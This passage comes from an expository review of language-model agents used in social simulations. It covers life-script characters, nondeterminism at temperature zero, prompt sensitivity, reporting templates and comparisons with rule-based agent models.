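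That is unsurprising, because the standard prompt tells the language model to choose evenly among the decks and not to learn. If it follows these instructions perfectly, its preference Π is zero for every deck, and the combined utility is 0.75*U*. The agent then chooses like the learning model, but somewhat more randomly. If the learning model alone would favour deck D over deck A by 16 to 1, the combined agent favours it by 8 to 1.

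A separate measure, the mean squared deviation between simulated and human choices over the course of the game, does test the match with people. Lower values mean a closer match, and the ranges cover three temperature settings. The middle column shows how far each language model's choices were from an even split when it was told to choose evenly.

| Language model | Distance from an even choice | Deviation from human choices |
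|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 1.00 to 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.031 | 1.59 to 2.01 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.315 | 6.81 to 8.27 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.264 | 9.94 to 12.07 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. The less a language model contributed, the better the agent matched people. Zuo and colleagues correctly conclude that the method needs a large model that follows instructions, but their ranking omits the learning model on its own, so it gives no evidence that any language model improved the match. The learning model's settings also came from the same participants whose choices it had to reproduce, which is easier than predicting the choices of new players.

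The agent also inherits the weaknesses of its engine. Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues simulated this learning model with about 778 million combinations of settings, and only 3% led to a preference for the bad decks, the pattern that matters most in studies of addiction. A rival model, Value plus Sequential Exploration, produced this preference with about 25% of combinations and fitted better overall across 45 datasets with 1,428 participants. The right settings for a heroin user may lie within that 3%, but a researcher who wants to simulate addiction would do well to try the other engine, and BioLLMAgent's design allows this. Zuo and colleagues swapped in a different learning model for a second task, on choosing between immediate and delayed rewards.

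Adding a language model gives researchers a way to control the agent in plain English. When Zuo and colleagues replaced the neutral prompt with principles from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as a warning that high immediate rewards often carry hidden costs, the simulated players, especially those modelled on drug users, chose the good decks more often. The study includes no data on people who received such advice, so it is unknown whether patients would respond in the same way. The prompt also comes close to telling the player which decks to pick.

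Zuo and colleagues also connected 100 of these agents in a network and gave each a "health score", which is its score on the gambling task, rescaled. The average was 0.70 without any intervention, 0.75 when the 20 worst players received the therapy prompt, and 0.95 when all 100 received an educational prompt. They hypothesize that educating a whole community may work better than treating individuals. The comparison can't support that hypothesis, because the educational prompt reached five times as many agents.

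## Life scripts written into the agent's personality

A designer can also write the script in ordinary prose, put it in the prompt and let the model decide how much weight to give it. The script then doesn't rule out any reaction, whereas state machines and formulas rule out some in code. This design is close to free generation, since the free farmer already has a description as a proud widow who hates to owe money. A life script would add how her dealings usually turn out: she refuses help, fails on her own and concludes that nobody cares. The program would then generate several replies and have the model pick one, partly by how well it fits that story.

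### Berne's theory and the evidence for it

Transactional analysis is a theory of personality and a form of psychotherapy that the psychiatrist Eric Berne developed in the late 1950s. It describes people as moving between three *ego states*. In the Parent state they act on rules and attitudes learned from their parents, in the Adult state they respond to present facts, and in the Child state they feel and react as they did when they were small. A *life script* is a plan for one's life formed in childhood, which Berne calls an "unconscious life-plan" in *The Games People Play*. A *game* is a repeated exchange that has a hidden motive and moves towards a "well-defined, predictable outcome" (Berne, quoted in The Marginalian, 2022).

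Berne's main example is Mrs White, who complained that her domineering husband had kept her from learning to dance. When he became more indulgent, she signed up for classes and discovered that she was terrified of dance floors. His ban had protected her from this fear, which her complaint had hidden.

Transactional analysis has better evidence as a therapy than as a theory. Vos and van Rijn (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Transactional Analysis Treatments and Their Predictors*, pooled 41 clinical trials. In the randomised trials, clients' symptoms improved by about 0.6 standard deviations more than symptoms in control groups. But other therapies work about as well, and Vos and van Rijn tentatively attribute the improvement to features the therapies share, such as a good relationship between client and therapist. A treatment's focus on this relationship had a correlation of 0.55 with improvement.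 Analysing the client's life script had a correlation of only 0.28, which would explain about 8% of the variation in improvement.

Even specialists have trouble identifying a life script. In *Client Assessment in Transactional Analysis*, Johnsson (2011) and two other experienced analysts independently assessed ten of his former therapy clients. Their agreement on the main parts of the script averaged 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well on each client's basic attitude to himself and others, but at the first assessment they had no agreement on which particular game a client played. *A Systematic Review of Psychometric Transactional Analysis Instruments* (Vos and van Rijn, 2021) examined 56 questionnaires, and the best validated ones measure ego states or basic attitudes rather than life scripts.

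An agent that follows its life script perfectly matches the theory behind the script, but this does not show that it behaves like a person. The agent depends most on the theory's ideas about scripts and games, which are the least well supported.

### Jordan, Alex and the financial report

Zamojska and Chudziak (2025), in *Games Agents Play*, built agents of this kind in a system called Trans-ACT. Each character consists of four sub-agents, all running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Three of them represent the Parent, the Adult and the Child. Whenever the character has to speak, the system goes through these steps:

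1. Each ego state searches its own store of memories for situations like the present one. A memory records what happened, how the character reacted, the emotions involved and the tone of voice.
2. The ego state judges whether the memory is relevant and can search again, up to five times in total. If it finds nothing useful, it makes up a response without one.
3. Each ego state proposes a reply.
4. The fourth sub-agent chooses one of the three replies. Its criteria are relevance to the situation, progress towards a resolution, social appropriateness and agreement with the character's life script.

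The life script is one of four criteria, which have no published weights. But the designers also wrote the memories and the descriptions of the ego states, so they influenced the outcome outside the fourth step too.

The test scene comes from a game that transactional analysts call "Stupid", in which someone acts helpless to get attention and support. The scene opens with Alex pointing out a crucial mistake in a financial report. Jordan's life script makes him avoid responsibility and rely on others to solve his problems, and his Child state is panicky. Alex's script is to fix other people's mistakes to prove his worth. Each agent has five memories relevant to the problem and five irrelevant ones, to test whether the search finds the relevant ones.

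The agents played the expected game. Jordan answered mostly from his Child state, complaining that his head was spinning and wishing he were as smart as Alex. Alex announced that he would handle it, pointed out specific errors such as incorrect data entries, and mixed authority with sympathy. The two then got stuck in a loop in which Jordan acted helpless and Alex came to the rescue.

#### Is the loop a success?

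The loop is roughly what one would expect from the theory, in which games repeat. Anyone who had read the two life scripts could have predicted how the scene would go.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instructions came close to describing the scene. A model told to play a helpless man and a compulsive fixer will write helpless lines for the first and offers of help for the second. GPT-4o might well have produced the same dialogue from one ordinary paragraph per character, without ego states, memories or a separate choice between replies. The study didn't test that version, or one without life scripts. It also used only one scenario, so it can't show whether the scripts make Jordan predictable in a new situation, such as when someone asks him to help with a mistake Alex made.

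The loop also doesn't fully fit the theory. In Berne's account, a game has a payoff, a dramatic moment when the hidden motive takes effect. If someone asks for reassurance, gets it and then turns it against the person who gave it, the last step makes the exchange a game. Zamojska and Chudziak report no such moment between Jordan and Alex. A life script is also meant to repeat over many years, with different people. It doesn't require someone to keep making the same move within one conversation, and a real colleague in Alex's position would probably lose patience, or correct the report and end the conversation.

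The loop suits a researcher who wants the same game to start whenever these two characters meet, but the characters then fail to adapt, even though progress towards a resolution was one of the criteria for choosing a reply. Perhaps the life script outweighed that criterion, or perhaps the model counted Alex's taking over as progress. A designer could check the weights in a formula, but here a language model makes the choice, and the published results don't explain it.

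Zamojska and Chudziak treat the loop as something to fix, even though their conclusion says that the design prevents agents from "going in circles". They suggest giving Jordan's Adult state some memories of self-reliance. This might well work, but only by making Jordan less helpless, which undermines the script. Another suggestion, to let frustration trigger Alex's Child state, seems better. Alex would still be a rescuer, but eventually he would snap and the game would end. They also propose adding "trading stamps", the term in transactional analysis for bad feelings that a person saves up until a small annoyance sets off a large reaction.

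Berne's check for whether an exchange is really a game would make a good test for these agents. One person refuses to play, and the other should then try harder to keep the game going and, if that fails, fall into bewildered despair. Suppose Alex hands the report back and says Jordan is perfectly able to correct it. If Jordan pleads more urgently and then breaks down, he is following the theory in a situation his prompt doesn't describe. If he repeats that his head is spinning, he is probably just following his prompt's wording. If he cheerfully corrects the report, the life script has little influence on his behavior.

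### The same design with and without memories

Zamojska and Chudziak's December 2025 follow-up, *On the Role of Contextual Information and Ego States*, used more dialogues and a controlled comparison. The scene is a Monday project meeting. John, a junior software developer, has procrastinated and failed to submit a data analysis. Taylor, the project lead, has a life script of having to be perfect and in control. John's script is called "I Almost Make It". According to his prompt, he starts well but falters at crucial moments, considers himself flawed and others competent, and wants people to see him trying hard.

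Zamojska and Chudziak ran 22 dialogues in which the ego states could search their memories and 22 in which they could not. Each character spoke four times per dialogue, giving 88 replies per character in each condition.

| Replies | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| John's from his Child state | 10 of 88 (11%) | 15 of 88 (17%) |
| Taylor's from her Parent state | 8 of 88 (9%) | 18 of 88 (20%) |

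Both changes go in the direction the life scripts suggest, but the evidence is weak. If all the replies were independent, a difference as large as John's would arise by chance more than one time in four, and one as large as Taylor's about one time in 20. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the replies are not independent. As Zamojska and Chudziak point out, Taylor's critical remarks tend to bring out John's Child state.

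The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the life script, because John and Taylor had their scripts and ego states in both conditions. The paper's own formula makes this easy to see. The final reply *R* is

*R* = *D*({*r*<sub>Parent</sub>, *r*<sub>Adult</sub>, *r*<sub>Child</sub>}, *S*, *C*),

where *D* is the choice between the three proposed replies, *S* is the life script and *C* is the conversation so far. Switching off the memories changes the proposed replies but leaves *S* in place. To measure what the life script contributes, one would have to delete *S* and keep everything else, and then do the same with the ego states. A version with a single prompt containing all the same text would show whether the division into sub-agents is worth the trouble.

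The memories were written in advance, and each one includes a successful reaction, the emotions that go with it and a suitable tone, so turning them on gives the agent more script in the form of examples. In a published dialogue without memories, all eight replies come from the Adult state, and the two characters calmly agree on a new deadline. In the one with memories, Taylor criticises John for not communicating earlier, and John apologises and says it all felt overwhelming. The second conversation has more conflict and probably seems more lifelike, but no human judges rated the dialogues.

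The memories also made the agents less predictable in one sense. A guess that Taylor's next reply would not come from her Parent state is right 91% of the time without the memories and 80% of the time with them, and the entropy of whether she uses that state rises from 0.44 to 0.73 bits. As with the simulated counselling clients, adding to the script can make behaviour more varied when the model is uniformly reasonable by default. Some of that variety might be predictable from the previous remark, but the paper doesn't report how often a Parent remark from Taylor led to a Child reply from John.

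Counting ego states is an indirect way to measure whether a character follows its life script. In the calm dialogue without memories, John says that the report is "almost done" and promises to finish it the next day. This reply counts as Adult, but a man who always nearly succeeds might say the same thing. Whether he then delivers the report matters more, but every dialogue ends before the deadline. A simulation that continued through several deadlines would test the script much better.

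Zamojska and Chudziak plan to replace the model's choice between replies with a more transparent algorithm. It would weight each ego state using accumulated frustration and other measurements from the conversation, then blend the three proposed replies into a final one. This would bring the design closer to the numerical engines.

### Two ways for a teacher to step in

*TACLA* (Zamojska and Chudziak, 2025), a related training tool, adds some evidence on whether these characters respond to what others do. In it, two simulated pupils argue over a model of the solar system. Jacob hasn't finished Mercury, Emma berates him, and he blames himself. A teacher then either calmly asks which part is giving Jacob trouble or scolds Emma for how she talks to him. Each version ran 30 times with GPT-4.1 mini.

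A language model rated how far the teacher had resolved the conflict, on a scale from 1 to 5. Runs with the calm question averaged 3.73, and runs with the scolding averaged 2.17. The results were fairly consistent from run to run, with 80% of the calm runs scoring 4 and 80% of the scolding runs scoring 2. The pupils also moved between ego states as expected. Both used their Adult state more after the calm question, though Jacob kept slipping back into his Child state. Emma became defensive after the scolding. A life script in text therefore doesn't have to trap characters in a loop.

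However, much of this behaviour was already written into the prompts. Jacob's prompt assigns him the Adult state when someone asks him for information and the Child state when someone highlights his mistakes. The calm teacher asks him for information, so his shift to the Adult state mostly shows that the model followed an instruction. There was again no version without the life scripts, and pupils with a plain description might also have calmed down when the teacher asked a calm question. A model rated realism at 7.73 out of 10 after the calm question and 7.53 after the scolding, but both groups of pupils had the same scripts, so the ratings don't show whether the scripts made a difference. Zamojska and Chudziak say they still need to gather feedback from teachers, who would be better placed to judge whether real pupils behave this way.

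## Repeating a run and predicting the next one

The teacher's calm question settled the classroom quarrel better in some runs than in others, as expected when a model picks its words at random. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so a simulation should repeat exactly, like a rule-based one with a fixed random seed. In practice it often doesn't, and even when it does, this does little to help predict what the agents will do if the prompt changes.

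### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice. Each time, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, so the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

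*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changing order mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. The same prompt can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the service. The researchers also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got an identical result every time. This counts against a common explanation, that the chip's parallel cores may finish their shares of a sum in a varying order.

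They then asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

The fix is to make the order of the additions independent of the batch. One of the sums, for example, runs over everything the model has read so far. Ordinary software cuts that sum into as many pieces as it needs to keep the chip busy. The modified software uses a fixed piece size, so 1,000 items always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

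Other developers have since built the fix into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs and the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The guarantee covers a single combination of hardware and software, so a different chip may give a different output.

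### Hash tests at the forge

The system that simulates Artai and Enko, the warrior and the blacksmith, shows how much a designer has to control to get exact repetition. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado ran it on a local workstation and a cloud server, with the temperature at zero and only the top-ranked token allowed. They fixed the context length and batch size, switched off the Flash Attention optimisation, and unloaded the model from memory after every call. They also set the random seed to 42, which should have made no difference because no tokens were chosen at random.

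To compare runs, they removed the time stamps and computed a SHA-256 hash of every prompt and reply. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, here 64 characters long, that changes if even one letter of the text changes.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs in the same environment | identical |
| Two H100 machines with different driver versions | identical |
| An H100 and an RTX 5080 | different from the second turn |
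| An H100 with the model kept in memory between calls | different from the second turn |

The H100 is a data-centre chip, and the RTX 5080 is made for desktop computers. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado attribute the third result to differences in how the two chips do arithmetic, and the fourth to intermediate results left over from earlier calls. The second explanation fits Thinking Machines' account. If the server has already stored part of a prompt, it processes only the rest, and may then do the sums in a different order.

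In the scene where Artai has the money, the two H100s produced matching runs both with and without the script. Exact repetition therefore came from the machine settings, not from the formula that picks each man's stance, so a designer can get a repeatable run without a scripted agent.

Conversely, the scene's wording diverged on the RTX 5080, but its ending was still open, as it was on the H100. Someone interested only in the ending could have predicted an open one without an exact replay.

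### From one changed token to a different decision

A rounding error matters only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. If the error changes which one is chosen, the rest of the character's line can change too. In a simulation, that line also enters the other characters' prompts, and perhaps their memories. If Enko asks for "hands" instead of "coins", Artai has to answer a different demand.

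Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, followed this process in a committee of five agents that spends 20 rounds choosing between three health-financing plans. They first confirmed that undisturbed reruns matched exactly in all 1,280 checks. Then they slightly changed the model's internal numbers once, while it was producing a single token, and observed the next ten tokens.

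The text changed in 604 of the 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the top two tokens had close scores, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the top token was far ahead. Nudges aimed at closing the gap between the top two tokens changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for nudges that widened it. Many of the nudges were far larger than any rounding error, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary server would make repeated runs diverge.

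Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions run to the end. The wording stayed different in all of them, but the agents' preferences or final decision changed in only four, three of which ended with a different decision. The sample is small, and the discussions were selected because they had already split. Still, the results suggest that many changed tokens never affect the outcome, although a few reverse it.

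An earlier experiment, reported in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), changed the input instead of the model's internals. A similar committee received 20 versions of each policy problem, all with the same facts and options: the original, ten rephrasings and nine changes of formatting. Exact reruns gave identical results, but the committee's decision often changed between versions. In the most fragile problems, decisions usually varied less when the agents judged independently, so discussion seems to magnify small differences.

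They also reran committees on commercial services at temperature zero, with identical wording, and measured how fast the runs drifted apart. The growth rate λ is the slope of log *D*(*t*), where *D*(*t*) is the average distance between the committees' preferences in round *t*. Between rounds 3 and 20, the distance grows by a factor of about *e*<sup>17λ</sup>. The table gives the results for one health-policy problem.

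| Committee | λ | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, written roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, written roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Giving the agents written roles, a light form of scripting, made one kind of committee less repeatable and the other kind more repeatable. Shortening the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to three worked more reliably, slowing the drift in all four problems tested. But agents with such short memories would be a poor choice for a simulation about grudges or debts.

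Even incidental details, such as agents' names, can make runs diverge. In the simulations in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), each run gave the agents new names and identifiers. The runs still differed at temperature zero, and two of the models showed more variation there than at some higher temperatures.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the drift on a larger scale, across 60,000 runs of agents that repair software. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread in success rates. Like a simulated townsperson, these agents act, observe and act again in a loop, though they don't represent people.

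### Repeatable and still surprising

Once a designer has solved these problems and can replay any run exactly, the next step is usually to change something, such as making the characters a little more cautious. TRIBE, a simulation of the Australian government bond market, shows what can happen then.

*Shifting Power* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) compares three ways of deciding whether a client is willing to trade in a market where dealers, known as market makers, trade directly with clients. In the conventional version, a random draw makes about 20% of clients available at each step. In the other two, GPT-4o-mini reads the client's holdings and answers yes or no, and the simulation randomly chooses whether the client buys or sells.

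| How clients decide | Average lifespan of agents (maximum 1,500 steps) | Client assets traded |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1,136 | 90% |
| Model, prompt with a slight aversion to trading | 27 | 0% |
| Model, prompt about timeliness | 365 | 7% |

In the second version, the clients never trade, so anyone who has seen one run can predict the next. Hardly anyone would have predicted the lack of trading from the prompt, though, because real investors are averse to risk and still trade bonds. In a rule-based model, a designer can lower the willingness to trade from 20% to 18%, but a phrase in a prompt can't be adjusted by a set amount. The yes-or-no question probably exaggerated the clients' reluctance, since a model that leans only slightly towards "no" may give that answer every time.

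In the third version, the model answered yes 57% of the time, which made 22.8% of clients available on average, slightly more than in the conventional version. Yet the agents' lifespan fell by two thirds. Vidler and Walsh attribute the drop to runs of refusals that left the market makers without partners, and report that the share of yes answers varied from 0% to 100% across groups of ten.

That range is weaker evidence than it looks. Even independent answers with a 57% chance of yes would produce ten refusals in a row about once in 4,600 groups of ten, and a long simulation has many such groups. The collapse is stronger evidence, because a plain random draw with almost the same average kept the market stable. The model's answers must have been clustered in time or concentrated among the clients whom the market makers needed most. Matching the average rate of a behaviour was therefore not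 enough to predict how the market would behave.

#### The same instruction in other words

The bond traders' instructions changed in meaning, but *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) kept the meaning constant. It compared language-model agents with a formula from opinion research, in which each agent's next opinion is the average of its neighbours' opinions, leaving out any that differ from its own by more than a set amount. The language-model agents had to do the same in words. The first prompt turned an agent's numerical opinion on free markets and planned economies into a post, the second had the agent read its neighbours' posts and update its view, and the third turned the new view back into a number.

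With the original prompts and 20 fully connected agents, the final number was on the wrong side of the debate in 11.8% of cases. In the third prompt, the researchers originally asked whether the opinion's sign was 1 and otherwise assumed it was −1. When they instead asked whether it was 1 or −1, the error rate rose to 44.0%. In a sparser network, the same rewording raised the rate only from 15.5% to 18.4%, so the size of the effect was hard to predict too. With Llama 3, removing line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts cut the average error from 2.1 points to 1.2 on a scale from −5 to 5.

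The rewording changed only the prompt used to read off the result, so the agents may have written much the same opinions as before and the measurement may have failed. A measurement error would still matter in a continuing simulation, because the wrong number would become the agent's opinion in the next round.

Ju and colleagues used Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now very old, but *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in much newer models. In that study, agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plainly worded persona and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive version of the same persona. The table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, from three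 kinds of rewriting.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Describing a persona in fuller prose almost always adds connotations, so some of the change in the first row may reflect content as well as format. Still, most researchers would treat the two personas as interchangeable, and two teams that used different ones could publish opposite findings.

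Interaction made the difference larger for three of the four models. The descriptive persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, and by 75 against a copy of itself. The effect may have grown because each defection provoked another. Interaction reduced the effect for DeepSeek-V3.2.

How stable an agent looks also depends on what researchers record. In a second simulation, 100 agents posted on a social network. When Ye and colleagues changed the personas from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2's agents took the same type of action, such as replying or staying silent, in 99.7% of paired cases. But they chose the same target only 55.1% of the time, and the network ended up less divided by opinion.

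### Letting runs differ between checkpoints

One response is to accept the variation and control where it can have lasting effects. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call the permitted region a "controlled variation space". It works as follows:

1. The designer fixes the starting state and the conditions that a result must meet, and decides which properties of the result matter to later steps. The system records the prompt, the model version and the settings.
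2. The model works freely, over several calls if necessary. Nothing it produces counts as official yet.
3. At the exit, a fixed check tests the result against the conditions.
4. If the result passes, it becomes the new official state and the starting point for the next stage. Otherwise it has no effect on the official state.

Two results *y* and *y*′ count as equivalent if π(*y*) = π(*y*′), where π picks out the properties that matter. At the forge, these might be who has the plough, who owes what, and when it is due. The farmer and the blacksmith could then talk for as long as they liked. Two conversations that end with the farmer owing the blacksmith a day's work would be equivalent, even if she wept in one and joked in the other. The check would reject a deal that included three coins she does not have.

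Mandl and colleagues wrote the proposal for regulated software development and have not measured its effects. Its division of labour is attractive for a simulation because the dialogue can be lively while the accounts stay sound. But it doesn't make the outcome predictable, because the check may accept credit, a day's work or the hen, and the village can still turn out differently from one run to the next.

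π is also harder to choose for people than for software. If only the debt passes the checkpoint, the blacksmith forgets that the farmer insulted him, but if the whole conversation passes, so does every accidental difference in wording. A designer could pass on a short summary, such as "insulted, still angry", but someone has to decide in advance which feelings to keep.

Evidence from related systems suggests that repeatability depends partly on when an agent's work is checked. Mandl and colleagues cite an experiment by Dhage in which agents repeated regulated tasks under various restrictions. State machines, forced tool choices and output checks had mixed effects on repeatability. Most configurations became fully repeatable only when code also checked the agent's plan before the agent used any tools.

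### Writing down every call

The other response is better reporting. Since 2006, many authors of agent-based models have described them using a template called ODD, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details, so that others can rebuild them. Its description of behaviour assumes equations or rules. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, add five blocks for agents that run on language models:

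- the agent's architecture, including its memory, its permitted actions and how it communicates;
- its identity, including the exact text and format of the persona;
- every model in use, with its version, settings and provider;
- every place where the simulation calls a model, including how code assembles the prompt, reads the answer and handles an answer it can't use;
- validation, including the number of runs and any tests with reworded prompts.

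To test whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published naming game. In it, 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs and each choose one of two letters. They score 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch, and eventually the whole group settles on one letter. The researchers made a baseline version and seven variants, each with a single change, and ran each version 20 times.

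In the baseline, 35% of runs settled on the letter that individual agents tended to favour. When the format or order of the memories, the scoring, the pairing or the treatment of unusable answers was changed, the share was between 30% and 55%, which is within the range of chance. Under the original instructions, the model had to forecast a player's choice as an outside observer. But when it was addressed as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on the favoured letter, about three times as fast.

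The original paper states this instruction, so the variant shows the effect of overlooking a stated detail rather than guessing a missing one. This mistake is realistic, because most people building a game would address the model as the player. With only 20 runs per version, the test could have missed moderate effects of the other choices. Downes and colleagues used a different model from the original study, so their result doesn't show that the original finding was wrong.

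They also checked 28 published simulations to see whether an independent programmer could rebuild the main model call. No paper specified it completely. Of the items on assembling the prompt and handling the answer, 43% were missing and 34% were only partly described. In 93% of the papers, readers could not learn how often the model had given an unusable answer. One person did all the scoring with a new checklist, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

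A complete report would make a study easier to rebuild, but Downes and colleagues have not yet tested how much it helps. Even a complete report can't guarantee the same result, because companies change or withdraw their models.

### What a fixed seed conceals

A fixed seed or a temperature of zero shows only one of the ways a run could go. Suppose the free farmer would ask for credit in 60% of runs and offer her hen in the other 40%. With one seed, the designer sees only one of these choices, and a hundred identical transcripts may give a false sense of certainty.

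Independent runs with different seeds give an estimate of how outcomes split. If an outcome's true share is *p*, its observed share in *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the farmer, 20 runs would usually give an estimate within about 21 percentage points of the true share, and 100 runs within about 10. All 20 naming games settled on the favoured letter, but that result is still compatible with a true share as low as 84%.

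One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. One success therefore doesn't show whether the agent would solve a task every time or was lucky. Similarly, if a simulated person steals in one run, we can't tell from that run alone whether they would steal every time or only occasionally.

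Setting the temperature to zero can also change what an agent typically does. The same model in a simpler agent program solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. A temperature of zero creates a further problem for simulated people, because real people vary. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran nine laboratory studies with language models. Higher temperatures widened the range of answers and brought it closer to the human range. They also produced more invalid answers, so the researchers allowed up to three attempts per answer.

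A wide spread is not necessarily realistic, and many runs of one prompt measure only part of the uncertainty. A thousand games with GPT-5.2's plain persona would give a precise estimate of how often it cooperates, but would not show that a more descriptive persona produces mostly defection. Researchers therefore need to vary the wording as well as the seed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper from Ye and colleagues' group, recommends choosing the alternative wordings before seeing any results and reporting the size of each effect. Current practice falls short of this, and 37% of the papers in Downes and colleagues' review did not even report the number of simulation runs.

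Fixed seeds are still useful for finding out why something happened. If the farmer steals the plough in run 63, a designer can replay that run, change the price or one of the blacksmith's lines, and see whether the farmer still steals it.

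## Rules and language models compared in the same simulated societies

A designer who replays the run in which the farmer steals the plough can replace the language model with a hand-written rule instead of changing the price, and leave everything else the same. Any difference beyond the ordinary variation between runs then comes from that replacement. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built for such swaps and reports several simulated societies in which both rules and models made the decisions.

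### A formula with a replaceable part

The platform is organised around a formula that Zhang and colleagues take from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

*B* = *f*(*P*, *E*).

*P* is the population, *E* is the environment, *B* is the resulting behaviour, and *f* is whatever turns an agent's situation into an action. At the forge, *P* would be the farmer and the blacksmith, *E* would include the price and the farmer's two coins, and *B* might be a request for credit. The function *f* could be a line of code that makes the farmer request credit 70% of the time, a prompt to a language model, or a hybrid in which different agents decide in different ways.

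At each step, *f* receives an agent's observation and a record of its last few actions, and returns a typed action, such as "move" with the name of a district. The rest of the code runs the same way with a rule or a model. Each action has a label showing whether it came from a model, a rule, a fallback or a replay, so a researcher can count how many decisions the model made.

### Ten classical models

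Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ten well-known agent-based models, including models of a traffic jam, a flock of birds, a spreading rumour and a crowd leaving a room. The models have between 40 and 810 agents and run for 30 to 200 steps. The researchers ran each one ten times with its original rules and three times with each of the language models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

The most famous of the ten is the segregation model that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Residents of two groups live on a grid, and each one moves to an empty cell if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. With a threshold of 3/8, a resident with eight neighbours stays even when only three belong to its group, yet the grid still separates into large blocks. When a resident leaves, nearby members of its group lose a similar neighbour, and some of them then fall below the threshold and leave too.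 As a result, residents leave mixed areas and stay in areas dominated by one group.

To compare a run with the rules, the researchers computed a *consistency score* from a few measures of the outcome:

score = 1 − √[(1/*K*) Σ ((*x*<sub>k</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>)/*r*<sub>k</sub>)²].

Here *K* is the number of measures, *x*<sub>k</sub> is the run's result on measure *k*, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the average of the ten rule-based runs on that measure. Suppose that in a model of civil unrest, an average of 20% of agents end up rebelling and 50% in jail in the rule-based runs. A run with 22% rebelling and 45% in jail differs from each average by a tenth of that average, so it scores 0.90.

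Averaged over the ten simulation models, runs using the rules scored 0.911, short of 1 because most of the simulations involve chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885, so replacing the rules with a language model made little difference to these measures.

The true gap may be even smaller. The ten rule runs seem to be the same ten used to calculate the reference averages, and each run pulls the average towards itself. If so, a new run of the rules would be expected to score about 0.90, roughly level with two of the three models.

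The score of 0.911, which Zhang and colleagues call the upper bound for any way of deciding, is not a strict limit. Scores are higher for results closer to an average, so a population whose results vary less from run to run than those of the rule-based population can score higher. This seems to be why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored higher than the rules in the Minority Game, in which 301 players each pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins.

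The widest gap came in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where fixed strategies play one another for 200 turns. One such strategy is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Repeated rule-based tournaments are almost identical, so the rules score close to 1 and every mistake by a model adds to the gap. A mistake can also have lasting effects. With the usual payoffs, two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3 points each per turn. If one defects by mistake at the start, they take turns defecting, and each alternates between 5 points and 0, for an average of 2.5, or 17% less. The gap is good evidence that code follows an exact rule better than these models do, but it doesn't show which would be the better stand-in for a human player.

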